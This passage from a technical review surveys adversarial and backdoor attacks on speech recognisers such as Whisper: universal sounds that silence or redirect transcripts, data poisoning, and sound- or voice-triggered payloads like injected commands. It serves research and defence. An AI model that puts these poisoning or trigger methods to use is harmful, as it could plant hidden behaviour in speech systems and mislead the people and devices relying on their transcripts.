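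| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

The crafted noise did more damage to Whisper large than white noise about 3,000 times as powerful. Whisper small made far fewer errors under white noise than the recogniser in the first row, which is similar in size, but about as many under crafted noise. Whisper's huge training set therefore seems to protect it much better against ordinary noise than against an attacker.

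Olivier and Raj could also choose what the model transcribed. They took 17 recordings and tried to make each model transcribe them as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Success rates ranged from 53% to 100%, mostly at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 41 dB. Whisper large produced the sentence for 14 of the 17 recordings, but the ratio averaged 26.6 dB, which means the noise was about seven times as powerful as at 35 dB. That average is also below the 30 dB minimum they set for a success, so 14 is probably too high by their own rule.

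### One sound for many recordings

Noise tailored to one recording is slow to compute and rarely works on other recordings. Each chosen-text attack on Whisper medium took about 25 minutes of computing, too long to use against someone who is still speaking. Lu and colleagues computed five noises, each meant to empty the transcript of a single recording, and the noises worked on new recordings 0.7% of the time on average. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes it once, in advance, for speech that nobody has recorded yet.

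The method resembles training. Ordinary training calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, calculates how each measurement in the sound's waveform affects the loss, and adjusts the sound s to minimise

average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(s combined with recording i, attacker's text)

The sum runs over N training recordings. The attacker can play the sound before the speech or over it, and usually caps its loudness. The loss is the one used to train the model, with the attacker's text in place of the correct transcript.

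Suppose the attacker wants an empty transcript, and the training recordings are the forklift sentence and a thousand others. A change that empties the transcript only for the forklift sentence barely lowers the average loss, so optimisation favours changes that work whatever the speaker says. The sound also has little capacity to memorise particular recordings, because at 0.64 seconds it consists of only 10,240 numbers. Raina and colleagues found that further optimisation only made such sounds more effective on new speech.

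### The same attack on three decoders

Lu and colleagues trained an attention model, a transducer and a CTC model on LibriSpeech. Each had about 10 million parameters and the same encoder design, so the models differed mainly in their decoders. They computed four-second sounds for each model and tested the sounds on 2,620 new recordings. They counted a success only if the whole transcript matched the target.

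| Decoder | "thank you", sound before speech | Empty, sound before speech | "thank you", sound over speech | Empty, sound over speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Transducer | 35.7% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| CTC | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Lu and colleagues blame the attention mechanism. They plotted its weights for one attacked recording, and the decoder attended only to the beginning, where the sound was, and ended the text after writing the target. The transducer and CTC decoders must process every frame, so clean speech after the sound can still add words. This fits the transducer's results. When the sound lay over the speech, the attack succeeded much less often on recordings longer than four seconds. When the sound came first, the length of the speech made little difference, perhaps because the sound had already disturbed the transducer's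 memory of its output. CTC has no such memory and labels each frame independently.

The attention model may have been unusually fragile, though. Adding four seconds of silence before the speech raised its word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9%, while the CTC model stayed at 3.6%. Part of the gap between the two models could therefore come from how well each handles an unfamiliar opening.

The zeros for CTC may also understate the attack's effect. Lu and colleagues noticed that their sounds contained something like the spoken target, so a CTC model might write "thank you" for the sound and then transcribe the speech correctly. The strict test would count that as a failure, even though the attacker would have inserted a phrase.

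Lu and colleagues did not try to hide the sounds, which could be as loud as a normal audio file allows. The sound that emptied the attention model's transcripts peaked at only about 3% of the speech's peak level, while the transducer's sound peaked at two thirds. Capping the transducer's sound at about 6% of the maximum allowed cut its success rate from 41.2% to 3.3%.

The attack rarely or never worked with long targets, even on the attention model. It succeeded on 66.9% of recordings when the target was "To be or not to be", but on only 1.6% when the target also included "that is the question". It never succeeded with a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus.

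CTC's resistance disappears when the attacker will accept any wrong transcript. Lu and colleagues also computed universal sounds to maximise errors, which raised the word error rate to 106% for CTC, 88% for the transducer and 76% for the attention model.

### Why a resistant model can still learn a backdoor

CTC models can be poisoned even though they are hard to attack with a universal perturbation, as Krčo and colleagues' voice-triggered backdoor shows. With a universal perturbation, the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for a sound that exploits them. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose the sound in advance, and training adjusts the weights to respond to it. A small change to the weights can therefore create a response that the original model may have lacked.

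The limit on target length doesn't apply to backdoored models either. In an untampered model, the perturbation alone has to produce every word of the target. A backdoored model can store the payload in its weights, so the trigger only has to be recognisable. This is how a tampered Whisper could insert a complete request for a $5,000 transfer when one particular person spoke.

The decoder comparison suggests that a poisoner could exploit an attention decoder's existing ability to attend to one sound, write a few words and stop. A backdoor that cuts transcripts short might need to change little more than when the decoder does this. Nobody has shown that such a backdoor takes fewer poisoned examples in an attention model than in a CTC model.

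### Silencing Whisper

The attack on the end-of-text token works on Whisper itself. Raina and colleagues computed a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and played it before the speech. These sounds left between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts empty, whereas a random sound had no effect.

They describe the sound as an acoustic version of the token, because it makes the decoder choose that token first. To test this, they measured how strongly small changes in the audio affected the first token's probability. When the attack on Whisper medium succeeded, the model was about 24 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When it failed, the model was more sensitive to the speech.

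The attack failed mostly on longer recordings. With Whisper medium, the recordings it failed to silence normally produced 43 words on average, against 17 for those it silenced. The attack still cut the 43-word average to 25, almost entirely by deleting text. Even the longer recordings were fairly short. In a long recording, Whisper's software would presumably transcribe later 30-second windows as usual, since the sound would be present only in the first.

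Raina and colleagues computed the sounds using audiobook readings, but the sounds also made the models output nothing for at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC programmes and volunteers. When the models translated speech from four languages, the tiny model's sound still left at least 94% of translations empty, but the medium model's sound did so for only 11% to 51%. A sound that imitates the end token perfectly should work for either task, so the medium model's sound seems to depend partly on the task it was made for.

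*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) repeated the attack on two small English-only models, silencing 93% of 250 TED recordings on one and 94% on the other. Raina and colleagues had capped the sound at 2% of the maximum amplitude and expected it to resemble static. Wong and Shen found that the attack still largely worked at a quarter of that amplitude, or with a sound about 0.4 seconds long. Filtering out the highest frequencies weakened the attack, while telephone-style compression had no effect. Most of these results come from single runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

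A defender might check a suspicious copy of Whisper for a backdoor by looking for a short sound that always produces an empty transcript. Clean copies have such sounds too, so finding one wouldn't show that somebody had tampered with the model.

### Changing the task and the language

A sound can make the decoder behave as if the task token were different, even though it can't replace the token. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) set Whisper medium to transcribe French and computed sounds that made an English translation of the speech the most likely output.

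With the weakest sound, which was as short and quiet as the muting sound, about 43% of the output was English. Allowing ten times the amplitude at the same length raised this to 62%, and a five-second sound with almost no loudness limit reached 98%. Switching Whisper medium's task was therefore much harder than silencing it under the same limits, probably because the decoder had to write a whole translation while the task token specified a different task.

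Whisper usually wrote each recording entirely in English or entirely in French, and a stronger sound switched more recordings to English. With the strongest sound, the English was about as good as Whisper's normal translation from French. Tests with German, Russian and Korean also produced over 95% English, but the translations were worse.

In the Russian test, 167 translations began with the phrase "however, it is clear that", compared with one when Whisper translated without the sound. Raina and Gales suspect that the sound had become an acoustic version of the phrase. The sound acted much like a trigger with a payload, although nobody had chosen the words or changed the model.

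The language token is easier to attack because Whisper normally predicts it from the audio. Olivier and Raj computed one 30-second noise that pushed Whisper medium towards identifying speech as Serbian. At about 40 dB, the noise raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points across seven languages. Setting the language in advance should block this attack, but Raina and Gales' result suggests that a sound made to override a supplied token might still work.

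### Larger models

The largest model in the Whisper muting experiments was medium. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) went on to test two speech language models. Qwen2-Audio connects Whisper large-v3's encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model, while Granite-Speech uses a different encoder and an 8-billion-parameter language model.

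A 0.64-second sound never silenced Qwen2-Audio, but a 3.2-second one did 99.9% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the need for a longer sound to the model's size, though its training and design also differ from Whisper's. On Granite-Speech, a 3.2-second sound silenced 98.5% of recordings when the software always picked the most likely next token. This fell to 46.0% when the software compared several candidate transcripts and favoured longer ones. How the software chooses its output can therefore matter as much as the model, although Granite's word error rate was still 58% even then.

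Other sounds overrode written instructions. When Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, one sound made it transcribe the English instead. These transcripts had a word error rate of 6.3%, close to the usual 5.2%.

They also computed sounds that worked selectively. One silenced 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. Another silenced 85.4% of English recordings and none of the French ones. These sounds use distinctions that the untampered model had already learned, although the effect resembles a backdoor that needs both a sound and a certain kind of speaker.

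An attacker who only wants errors can also make larger CTC models fail badly. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked two Whisper models and two CTC models, wav2vec2 and MMS, with quiet noise computed separately for each recording, in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Averaged over the languages, the word error rates were 143% and 148% for the Whisper models and 115% and 137% for the CTC models. Whisper tended to invent text, while the CTC models made many local errors.

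CTC's advantage therefore still applies mainly to attacks where the attacker chooses the output, and the evidence for it comes from Lu and colleagues' small models. Nobody appears to have repeated their three-way test with universal sounds on large models.

### From one model to another

All these attackers computed the sound from some model's weights. They can attack a private model only if the sound transfers to it.

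Muting sounds transfer poorly even within the Whisper family. Raina and colleagues found that sounds made for the tiny or medium model silenced none of the recordings on the other sizes they tried, and Wong and Shen got the same result with tiny and small. This is probably because the end token has no natural sound. All Whisper models learn roughly what "zoo" sounds like, but nothing in training gives them a common sound for the end of the text.

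An attacker can optimise one sound against several models at once, but with limited success. When Raina and colleagues tried this with four English-only models, the sound muted over 95% of recordings on tiny and medium but none on base and small. Running two different models and comparing their transcripts should therefore expose many muting attacks, though this takes more computing.

Sounds that cause general errors transfer better between some models. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) computed universal noise at 20 dB against a CTC model and raised its word error rate from 2% to between 10% and 19%. The same noise produced an average error rate of 8.5% on another CTC model and 4.6% on Whisper small, whose normal rate is 4%. They also used a language model to predict a speaker's next words and shape the noise in real time. This raised the first model's error rate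 to as much as 35.6% but affected Whisper even less. Whisper small is vulnerable to noise made with its own weights, so its resistance here comes at least partly from being a different kind of model.

In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Whisper small to compute universal noise and tried it on three commercial services. At least half the characters were wrong in 60% to 84% of the transcripts. However, the noise was about five times as powerful as the speech, so loudness may explain much of the result. In Olivier and Raj's test, Whisper small got 52% of words wrong with white noise only as powerful as the speech.

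*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters the features of recorded speech and synthesises new audio from them, instead of adding noise. Audio made to mislead Whisper small also misled Whisper tiny, Whisper large and some CTC models.

Attacks transfer most strongly from a public model to a fine-tuned copy of it. Nafez and colleagues computed noise for each recording using only the public weights, then tested it on privately fine-tuned versions. The noise raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Keeping a fine-tuned Whisper model's weights secret is therefore poor protection when anyone can download the original.

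Nafez and colleagues reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8% by adding noise computed against the public model to the fine-tuning data, but the error rate on clean speech rose to 18.9%. An attacker who knows the defence can train a similarly protected copy and compute noise against that copy. For Whisper medium in Polish, this raised the error rate under attack from 24.2% to 44.1%. The noise in these experiments was tailored to each recording and meant only to cause errors, so it is still unknown whether a universal muting sound would work after fine-tuning.

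### Through a loudspeaker

Raina and colleagues, Raina and Gales, and Wong and Shen all joined their sounds to the recordings digitally. If the sounds were played in a room, the loudspeaker, echoes and microphone would alter them before they reached the model. Raina and colleagues warn that background noise could disrupt a very quiet sound.

Some crafted audio still works when played aloud, at least in a task other than transcription. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes sounds that make audio language models comply with forbidden requests. Simulating a room's distortions while computing the sounds made them much more effective through the air. At three metres, success rates were still 30% to 70% across eight models.

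Wong and Shen found that the muting sound worked best at the very start of the recording. An attacker who uploads a file can easily put it there, but an attacker in the room would have to know when the microphone was about to start recording.

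## Backdoors set off by a sound

Before anyone poisoned Whisper, researchers planted sound-triggered backdoors in much simpler models.

### Triggers in single-word classifiers

A single-word classifier takes a clip of about one second and picks one label from a short list, such as "on", "off" and "stop". To plant a backdoor, the attacker mixes a trigger into some training clips and changes their labels to one chosen word. Many of these experiments used Speech Commands, a public collection of recordings of people saying single words.

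In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, first published in 2023, Xin, Lyu and Ma tested rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers on two models that each recognize ten words. At a poisoning rate of 5%, each sound produced the attacker's chosen word in at least 96% of tests, while accuracy on clean clips fell by at most about two percentage points. A tenth of a second of rain was enough for a success rate above 90%. Xin, Lyu and Ma preferred everyday sounds because people ignore them, and because real rain can set off the backdoor with no attacker nearby.

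Anyone who listens to a poisoned clip can notice that its label is wrong, so Xin and colleagues also tried adding the trigger without changing any labels. This works if the attacker adds rain only to clips of the target word, so the model learns to associate rain with that word. On one classifier, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 1,000 poisoned clips, or 5% of the set. If the ten words were about equally common, those clips made up roughly half of the target word's clips, which is a lot for an outsider to control.

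A trigger that comes from a loudspeaker has another problem, because echoes and background noise change it before it reaches the microphone. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, made the echo itself the trigger. Walls return delayed, weaker copies of a voice, and the microphone records the sum:

recorded(t) = Σ h(k) × spoken(t − k)

Here h(k) is the strength of the sound that arrives k time steps late. The list of these strengths, called the room impulse response, depends on the room. Chen and colleagues estimated it from facts a visitor could gather, such as the room's dimensions and wall materials. They then generated many similar echoes and applied them to training clips from one class, so that ordinary users in the same room wouldn't set off the backdoor.

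The attacker only has to walk into the room and speak. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time for spoken commands and more than 97% for speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, even at more than five metres from the microphone. It assumes that the walls and furniture stay mostly unchanged.

### Why a 21 kHz tone can't survive in 16 kHz audio

Unlike rain and echoes, the 21 kHz tone that Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used in *Can You Hear It?* is too high for people to hear. Long tones worked well with as few as 20 poisoned clips. On two of the three classifiers, splitting the tone into five short pieces spread over the clip worked clearly better than one continuous tone of the same total length. On one of them, the tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, where it overlaps the word. The researchers also set off the backdoor in a phone app by playing the tone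 aloud.

The attack only works if the audio's sampling rate is high enough to capture the tone. By the Nyquist theorem, a recording can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate. Speech Commands uses 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), which limits it to frequencies below 8 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues had to convert the clips to 44.1 kHz before they could add the tone.

At 16,000 measurements a second, the 21 kHz tone completes 21,000 / 16,000 = 1.3125 cycles between measurements, and a 5 kHz tone completes 5,000 / 16,000 = 0.3125. The difference is exactly one full cycle, so the two tones produce the same measurements. Recording software normally filters out everything above the 8 kHz limit, including this tone, before it reduces the sampling rate. Without that filter, the tone becomes a 5 kHz whistle that anyone who plays back the recording can hear.

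Xin and colleagues saw the effect when they tested a 21 kHz tone for comparison. The attack succeeded 99.79% of the time on a collection of eating sounds, but on Speech Commands it succeeded only 14.58% of the time with one classifier and 2.45% with the other. They attribute the low rates to Speech Commands' 16 kHz sampling rate. Their description of the set-up lists 44.1 kHz for Speech Commands and 16 kHz for the eating sounds, but it appears to swap the two figures, since Koffas and colleagues also give 16 kHz for Speech Commands.

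Whisper also works on audio sampled at 16 kHz, so the ultrasonic tone would be lost even if the microphone and the original file had captured it. But an attacker can still use ultrasound indirectly. Bartolini and colleagues describe an attack by Zheng and colleagues that exploits how microphones respond to ultrasound. The microphone picks up a trace at audible frequencies, which a 16 kHz recording can hold, and the attacker poisons the training data with a copy of that trace.

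### VenoMave: poisoning one recording in advance

A classifier returns one label for a whole clip, whereas a speech recogniser returns a sequence of words. In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2023) describe what they call the first attack on a recogniser through its training data. The attack uses targeted poisoning, so it needs no trigger.

The attack targeted a hybrid system trained to recognise spoken digits. A small neural network assigned every frame to one of 95 states, each a part of a word, and a language model turned the sequence of states into digits. For example, to make the system transcribe a recording of "three eight two" as "three nine two", the attacker has to make the network assign every frame of "eight" to a state that belongs to "nine".

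The attacker first works out which sequence of states is typical for "nine". Next, they find training recordings that contain those states and alter the waveform at just those frames, leaving the labels alone. The alterations make the frames resemble the target frame inside the network. For each target frame, the attacker minimises

distance = ‖target − average of poison‖² / ‖target‖²

"Target" is the network's last internal vector for the target frame, and "poison" stands for the corresponding vectors for the altered frames. The final layer separates states with straight boundaries, so if it assigns all the altered frames to a "nine" state, it must also assign every point between them to that state, including their average.

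However, the victim trains a new network from scratch, so its internal vectors will differ from the attacker's. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore computed the alterations against several trial networks at once, and trained new ones on the latest poisoned data before each round.

The attack succeeded on 26 of 30 recordings. It altered about 25 seconds of audio in a training set of just over four hours, or 0.17%. That figure understates the share of files the attacker needs access to, because the altered moments were apparently spread over about 388 of the 8,623 training recordings. Counted in recordings, the poisoning rate is 4.5%, close to the 5% in many backdoor experiments.

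Success fell to 75% when the attacker wanted to change both digits of a two-digit recording, and to 60% for three or four digits. On the larger Speech Commands collection, the attack worked for 11 of 15 recordings. Playing the chosen digit recordings aloud in simulated and real rooms lowered the success rate to between 33% and 73%.

Aghakhani and colleagues also trained an end-to-end model on data they had poisoned for the hybrid system, and 36.4% of the attacks still worked. But the hybrid networks had at most a few hundred thousand parameters, far fewer than any Whisper model, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work on Whisper.

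Human listeners who transcribed the poisoned recordings gave more than 85% of them their original labels. Filters that compare a transcript with the audio would probably pass most of these recordings, since their transcripts are correct.

### TrojanModel: changing the model instead of the data

In *TrojanModel* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2023), the attacker inserts a backdoor directly into a recogniser's acoustic model. The trigger is a sound unlikely to arouse suspicion, such as background music. *TrojanModel* reports high success rates with almost no effect on ordinary transcription. The attack also worked when a loudspeaker played the audio to a microphone.

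The attack does not require retraining the target model, so it would save an attacker computing and data. However, *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the attacks that need full control of the model, and describes it as optimising the acoustic model and the trigger together. Some training therefore probably takes place, even if the original network is unchanged. The attack suits someone who publishes a checkpoint, and searching the original training data would not reveal it.

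Wang and colleagues contrast it with CuckooAttack, which also targets full speech recognisers but only through poisoned data. In CuckooAttack, the attacker adapts the trigger using an extra collection of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

### Teaching Whisper tiny to add a phrase

Bartolini and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to backdoor large pretrained recognisers such as Whisper, described in a 2024 preprint by Mengara. Their attack is simpler because it only adds a sound to a recording and a phrase to the transcript.

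In their scenario, the robotics laboratory wants to steer a robotic vehicle by voice. The researchers had seven people each read 100 commands, from "stop" to a request to fetch a ball and take it to a particular robot arm. They used 560 of the 700 recordings for training. They made two noisy copies of each, one with industrial noise and one with the noise of an engineering laboratory, and added clips of background noise alone with blank transcripts, for a total of 1,700 training clips. The noise was meant to make more people want to download the set, because a model trained on such data copes better with a noisy workplace.

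They then poisoned the set with one of five trigger sounds:

- a finger snap, much shorter than half a second
- a car horn of between half a second and a second
- a forklift's reversing alarm with two beeps, about 1.5 seconds
- the same alarm with three beeps, about 2 seconds
- a hydraulic lift, between 2 and 3 seconds

The five phrases were "reboot", "shut down", "turn left", "Hey RV, stop" and "move forward and stop", where RV is the robotic vehicle. The 100 recorded commands included only one of these phrases, "Hey RV, stop", but they contained every word of the other four.

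The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, or 8, 17, 34 and 85 clips. Bartolini and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper tiny five times for each combination of five sounds, five phrases and four rates, for a total of 500 runs.

At 5%, the success rate averaged over the phrases approached 90% for every sound, whether it came before or after the speech. The longest phrase was not consistently harder to plant than the shortest, which is expected from a decoder that generates one token at a time.

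Four of the sounds also worked in clips with no speech. The hydraulic lift barely reached 60% in those clips, even at the highest poisoning rate. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell it from the background noise in the training set. The clips of pure noise had blank transcripts, so the model learned from them to write nothing for a sound much like the trigger. If they are right, this supports the idea that a trigger is harder to plant when similar sounds are common in the clean data.

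Poisoning changed the word error rate on clean speech by less than half a percentage point, and some poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one. Half a point is not negligible next to a starting error rate of around 1%, but the test set had only 70 recordings. If these averaged ten words, half a point amounts to three or four wrong words in total. Each "shut down" would have added two errors, so the payload is unlikely to have appeared on clean speech more than once or twice.

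The experiment was fairly easy for the attacker. The training and test recordings came from the same seven people. Each trigger also had only 8 to 12 recordings, so at the highest rate each recording occurred about seven to eleven times in training. The model may partly have learned those particular recordings, so another car's horn might work less well. Bartolini and colleagues chose the smallest Whisper model because larger ones need more powerful hardware. They joined all the sounds digitally and list the triggers' behaviour in a real room as an open question.

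### Where does the phrase go?

It is unclear whether the attack puts the trigger sound and the phrase at the same end or at opposite ends, and this affects what the result means. The printed algorithm puts them at opposite ends. Half of the poisoned clips get the sound before the speech and the phrase after the last spoken word, and the other half get the sound at the end and the phrase at the start. The diagram of the attack shows both at the start, and the accompanying text also reads as if they go to the same end.

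When a horn comes before the forklift sentence, the label in the diagram is "shut down do not move the forklift until noon", and the model can write the payload when it gets to the horn. The algorithm instead produces the label "do not move the forklift until noon shut down", so the decoder has to transcribe the whole sentence before writing a phrase for a sound that came seven words earlier.

If the algorithm is accurate, a success rate near 90% is good evidence that even Whisper's smallest decoder can link a sound to distant text, which would probably be much harder for a CTC model. If the diagram is accurate, the experiment shows only that Whisper can learn to write a phrase where a sound occurs, and a CTC model might do that nearly as well.

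### Replacing the whole transcript

For future work, Bartolini and colleagues suggest a different attack, in which the trigger makes the model replace the entire transcript. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues tried this on a speech language model in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025, revised 2026).

Their system had three parts: an encoder, a language model, and a small connector that converted the encoder's vectors into a form the language model could use. The main version used WavLM as the encoder and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the language model. They kept TinyLlama's weights fixed and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters. The system could also state a speaker's gender, age or emotion, and they attacked each of these tasks separately.

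Fortier and colleagues poisoned 5% of a 360-hour part of LibriSpeech, or about 18 hours of recordings. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, about as loud as the speech and mixed in at a random moment. For transcription, the backdoor was meant to make the model output "This is a malicious sentence." They counted a trial as a success only if the output matched that sentence exactly.

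A single click did not change the transcript, though it worked for the other tasks, for example by making the system label a speaker as angry. To change the transcript, Fortier and colleagues had to repeat the click throughout the recording at random intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds.

With repeated clicks, the attack succeeded for 99.2% of recordings when the encoder was WavLM. The success rate was 93.4% with the encoder from Whisper medium, 93.9% with wav2vec 2.0 and 90.8% with HuBERT. The small differences between encoders mean little, because they were not all trained the same way. The researchers trained all 24 layers of Whisper's encoder but only the last 15 of the others, because partial training of Whisper was unstable. Poisoning did not raise the word error rate on clean speech, which with Whisper's encoder was 4.4%, against 5.5% without the poison.

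### Which part learns the backdoor?

To check where in the three-part system the backdoor forms, Fortier and colleagues took some parts from a clean system, froze their weights, and trained only the remaining parts on the poisoned data. The table gives the success rates with WavLM as the encoder.

| Parts trained on poisoned data | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
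| Connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |

Keeping any single part of the model clean hardly helps. On its own, the encoder can learn nearly all of the transcription backdoor, while the connector learns part of it and the language model learns none.

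Fortier and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. The encoder creates all the information the system has about the audio, so it can easily add the trigger. The connector transforms that information and has some room to add to it. The language model only turns existing information into text, which could be why it can't learn the backdoor alone.

Other results in the table complicate this explanation. When the encoder stayed clean, the connector and the language model together still reached 91.0%, so a clean encoder must pass on some information about the clicks. The language model could apparently use such information in the emotion task, where it reached 57.1% alone. That is well above the rate of ordinary mistakes, since clips still came out as angry 17% to 19% of the time in other tests where the emotion backdoor mostly failed.

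The 0% therefore probably isn't due only to a lack of information about the trigger. The language model may be able to detect the clicks but not to override vectors that clearly represent other words. Its training was also limited to the adapters. Training all of TinyLlama's weights might have given a different result, but the experiment didn't test that.

If an attacker supplies a poisoned fine-tuning set, a developer who freezes the encoder and connector and adapts only the language model would probably be safe from this attack, but one who also trains the connector would not. An attacker who publishes only a poisoned encoder has a harder task, because the transcription backdoor disappeared when Fortier and colleagues trained the connector and language model on clean data.

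### Adding a phrase compared with replacing everything

The two Whisper-related attacks report similar success rates, but they ask the model to learn quite different things.

| | Adding a phrase | Replacing the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whisper tiny | Encoder, connector and TinyLlama |
| Trigger | One sound before or after the speech | Clicks repeated over the speech |
| Poisoned data at a 5% rate | 85 clips | About 18 hours |
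| Success rate | About 90% | 90.8% to 99.2% |

When an attacker adds a phrase to the label, as in "do not move the forklift until noon shut down", all seven spoken words remain and the model only has to learn to write two more. Replacing the whole label with "This is a malicious sentence" means the model has to ignore several seconds of clear speech.

Fortier and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why a single click failed. They suggest that a transcript depends on the whole sequence of frames and that one short sound can't affect distant ones, so the attack needs a "global override" of the acoustic features. They cite CuckooAttack as earlier evidence that a trigger affects only a limited stretch of the audio.

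They also compared the encoder's vectors for the same recording with and without the trigger, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the poisoned encoders, the similarity fell to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. This fits the idea that replacing a transcript takes a more drastic change. But the transcription recordings contained many clicks and the others only one, so the extra clicks may explain part of the larger drop.

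The trigger also may not have to influence every frame. That requirement would nearly hold for a CTC model, but this system generates its transcript one token at a time. Even in untampered models, short sounds can override whole transcripts, as Raina and colleagues' muting sounds did.

So the single click may have failed for a less fundamental reason. It came at a random moment and overlapped the speech, whereas Lu and colleagues got their best results with a sound at the start. It was also an ordinary click that nobody had optimised against the model. More poisoned data or a longer sound might have made the attack work.

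The closest comparison to the click is the finger snap in Bartolini and colleagues' experiment, which was also a single sound of well under half a second. The snap worked about as well as the longer triggers, so short length alone doesn't prevent a backdoor in a speech recogniser. It probably succeeded because the model only had to add a phrase, but the snap also had a stretch of audio to itself, and the two experiments used different models. Nobody appears to have compared adding a phrase with replacing the transcript in the same model. A direct test would be to train one copy to add a phrase after a single click and another to replace the transcript after the same click.

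The choice also affects how easy the attack is to notice. Adding "shut down" to the seven-word forklift sentence gives a word error rate of 2/7, or 29%, against a correct transcript, while replacing the sentence with the five-word payload gives 100%. Ngo and colleagues' filter for web data rejects segments that differ from a machine transcript by more than 70%, so it would probably remove the replaced transcript and keep the extended one.

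After the attack, though, an added phrase is easier to notice than a replaced transcript. Someone who reads "do not move the forklift until noon shut down" can see that something is wrong and still knows what the speaker said. A replaced transcript can be a normal sentence that no longer contains the real instruction. Replacement therefore suits an attacker who wants to suppress a command. If a robot carries out each command in turn, however, an added phrase may do just as much harm.

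### From mixed audio to a real room

Both attacks on large models mixed their triggers into the recordings digitally. Yun and colleagues, who planted backdoors in general speech encoders, set stricter conditions for a practical trigger. It has to work through ordinary speakers and microphones, over speech the attacker can't predict, and at any moment. It also can't drown out the speech, since a model would fail then anyway.

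The click in Fortier and colleagues' experiment met the timing condition only for tasks with a single answer. For transcription, the attacker would have to keep clicking for as long as the victim speaks. Krčo and colleagues' attack avoids this problem by using a person's voice as the trigger.

However, Fortier and colleagues spaced the clicks to resemble natural typing, and people often type during calls and meetings. If a modern keyboard sounds enough like the typewriter, the backdoor could replace transcripts when the attacker would rather keep it hidden. A backdoor triggered by a forklift alarm could also activate by accident in a warehouse with several forklifts. Neither experiment measured how often similar sounds set off the payload, so the false activation rate in a normal workplace could be much higher than the rate on clean test recordings.

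## Backdoors set off by a person's voice

A click or a car horn has to reach the microphone at the right moment. A voice trigger is there whenever the target speaks.

Earlier attacks came close to this. *VSVC* (2022) backdoored a keyword spotter using one speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable, as the trigger. It used a voice converter, software that makes a recording of one person sound like another. *Fake the Real* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2023) did much the same to four models that classify commands or speakers. With 1% of the training clips poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. But the attacker had to convert each new utterance before it reached the model.

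Ye and colleagues tested one of these models on the target speakers' own recordings, and none of the recordings triggered the backdoor. Speech converted to the wrong person's voice rarely triggered it. The model had apparently learned to react to the combination of a particular voice and the traces that the converter leaves in the audio.

Krčo and colleagues successfully used natural speech as the trigger. The attacker controls the fine-tuning, for example as the publisher of a checkpoint or an insider at the company that makes it. The attacker needs some public recordings of the target but does not tamper with the audio that the victim later transcribes.

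### Training in two stages

Ordinary training works against a voice trigger because the correct transcript doesn't depend on who is speaking. Krčo and colleagues therefore began by making the speaker's identity more prominent in the encoder's output. They fine-tuned the model on audiobook readings by 251 people, training it both to transcribe the readings and to produce encoder vectors from which a small added classifier could identify the reader. They then discarded the classifier and kept the fine-tuned encoder.

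In the second stage, they tied the payload to one person's voice. The training data combined the target's clips, labelled with the payload, and other people's clips, labelled with normal transcripts. Suppose the target and a colleague both say "do not move the forklift until noon". The target's clip is labelled "I am hacked", while the colleague's is labelled with the sentence itself. Since the words are identical, the model can fit both labels only by using the voice. Without the colleague's clip, it could learn to write the payload for everyone.

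The main target was the actor Judi Dench, who appears often in VoxCeleb2, a collection of celebrity interview clips from YouTube. The training set had two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning tool. The test used 190 real clips from other recording sessions. Keeping the sessions separate matters because clips from one interview share a microphone and a room, which the model could otherwise have learned to recognise instead of her voice.

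Adding the cloned speech raised Whisper-medium's success rate from 72.6% with the two minutes of real speech alone to 90.2%. Tripling the real speech to six minutes raised it only to 91.2%. Given Ye and colleagues' result, the clones might have taught the model a trigger that real speech lacks. The real clips in the training set probably prevented this, but Krčo and colleagues report no run with cloned speech alone.

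### One voice, then four more

The table gives the main results for Dench's voice. The Parakeet model is a 600-million-parameter version with CTC output. VoxPopuli consists of speeches from the European Parliament. The arrows show the word error rate before and after tampering.

| Measure | Whisper-medium | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| False activation, other people's interviews | 1.7% | 0% |
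| False activation, LibriSpeech and FLEURS | 0% | 0% |
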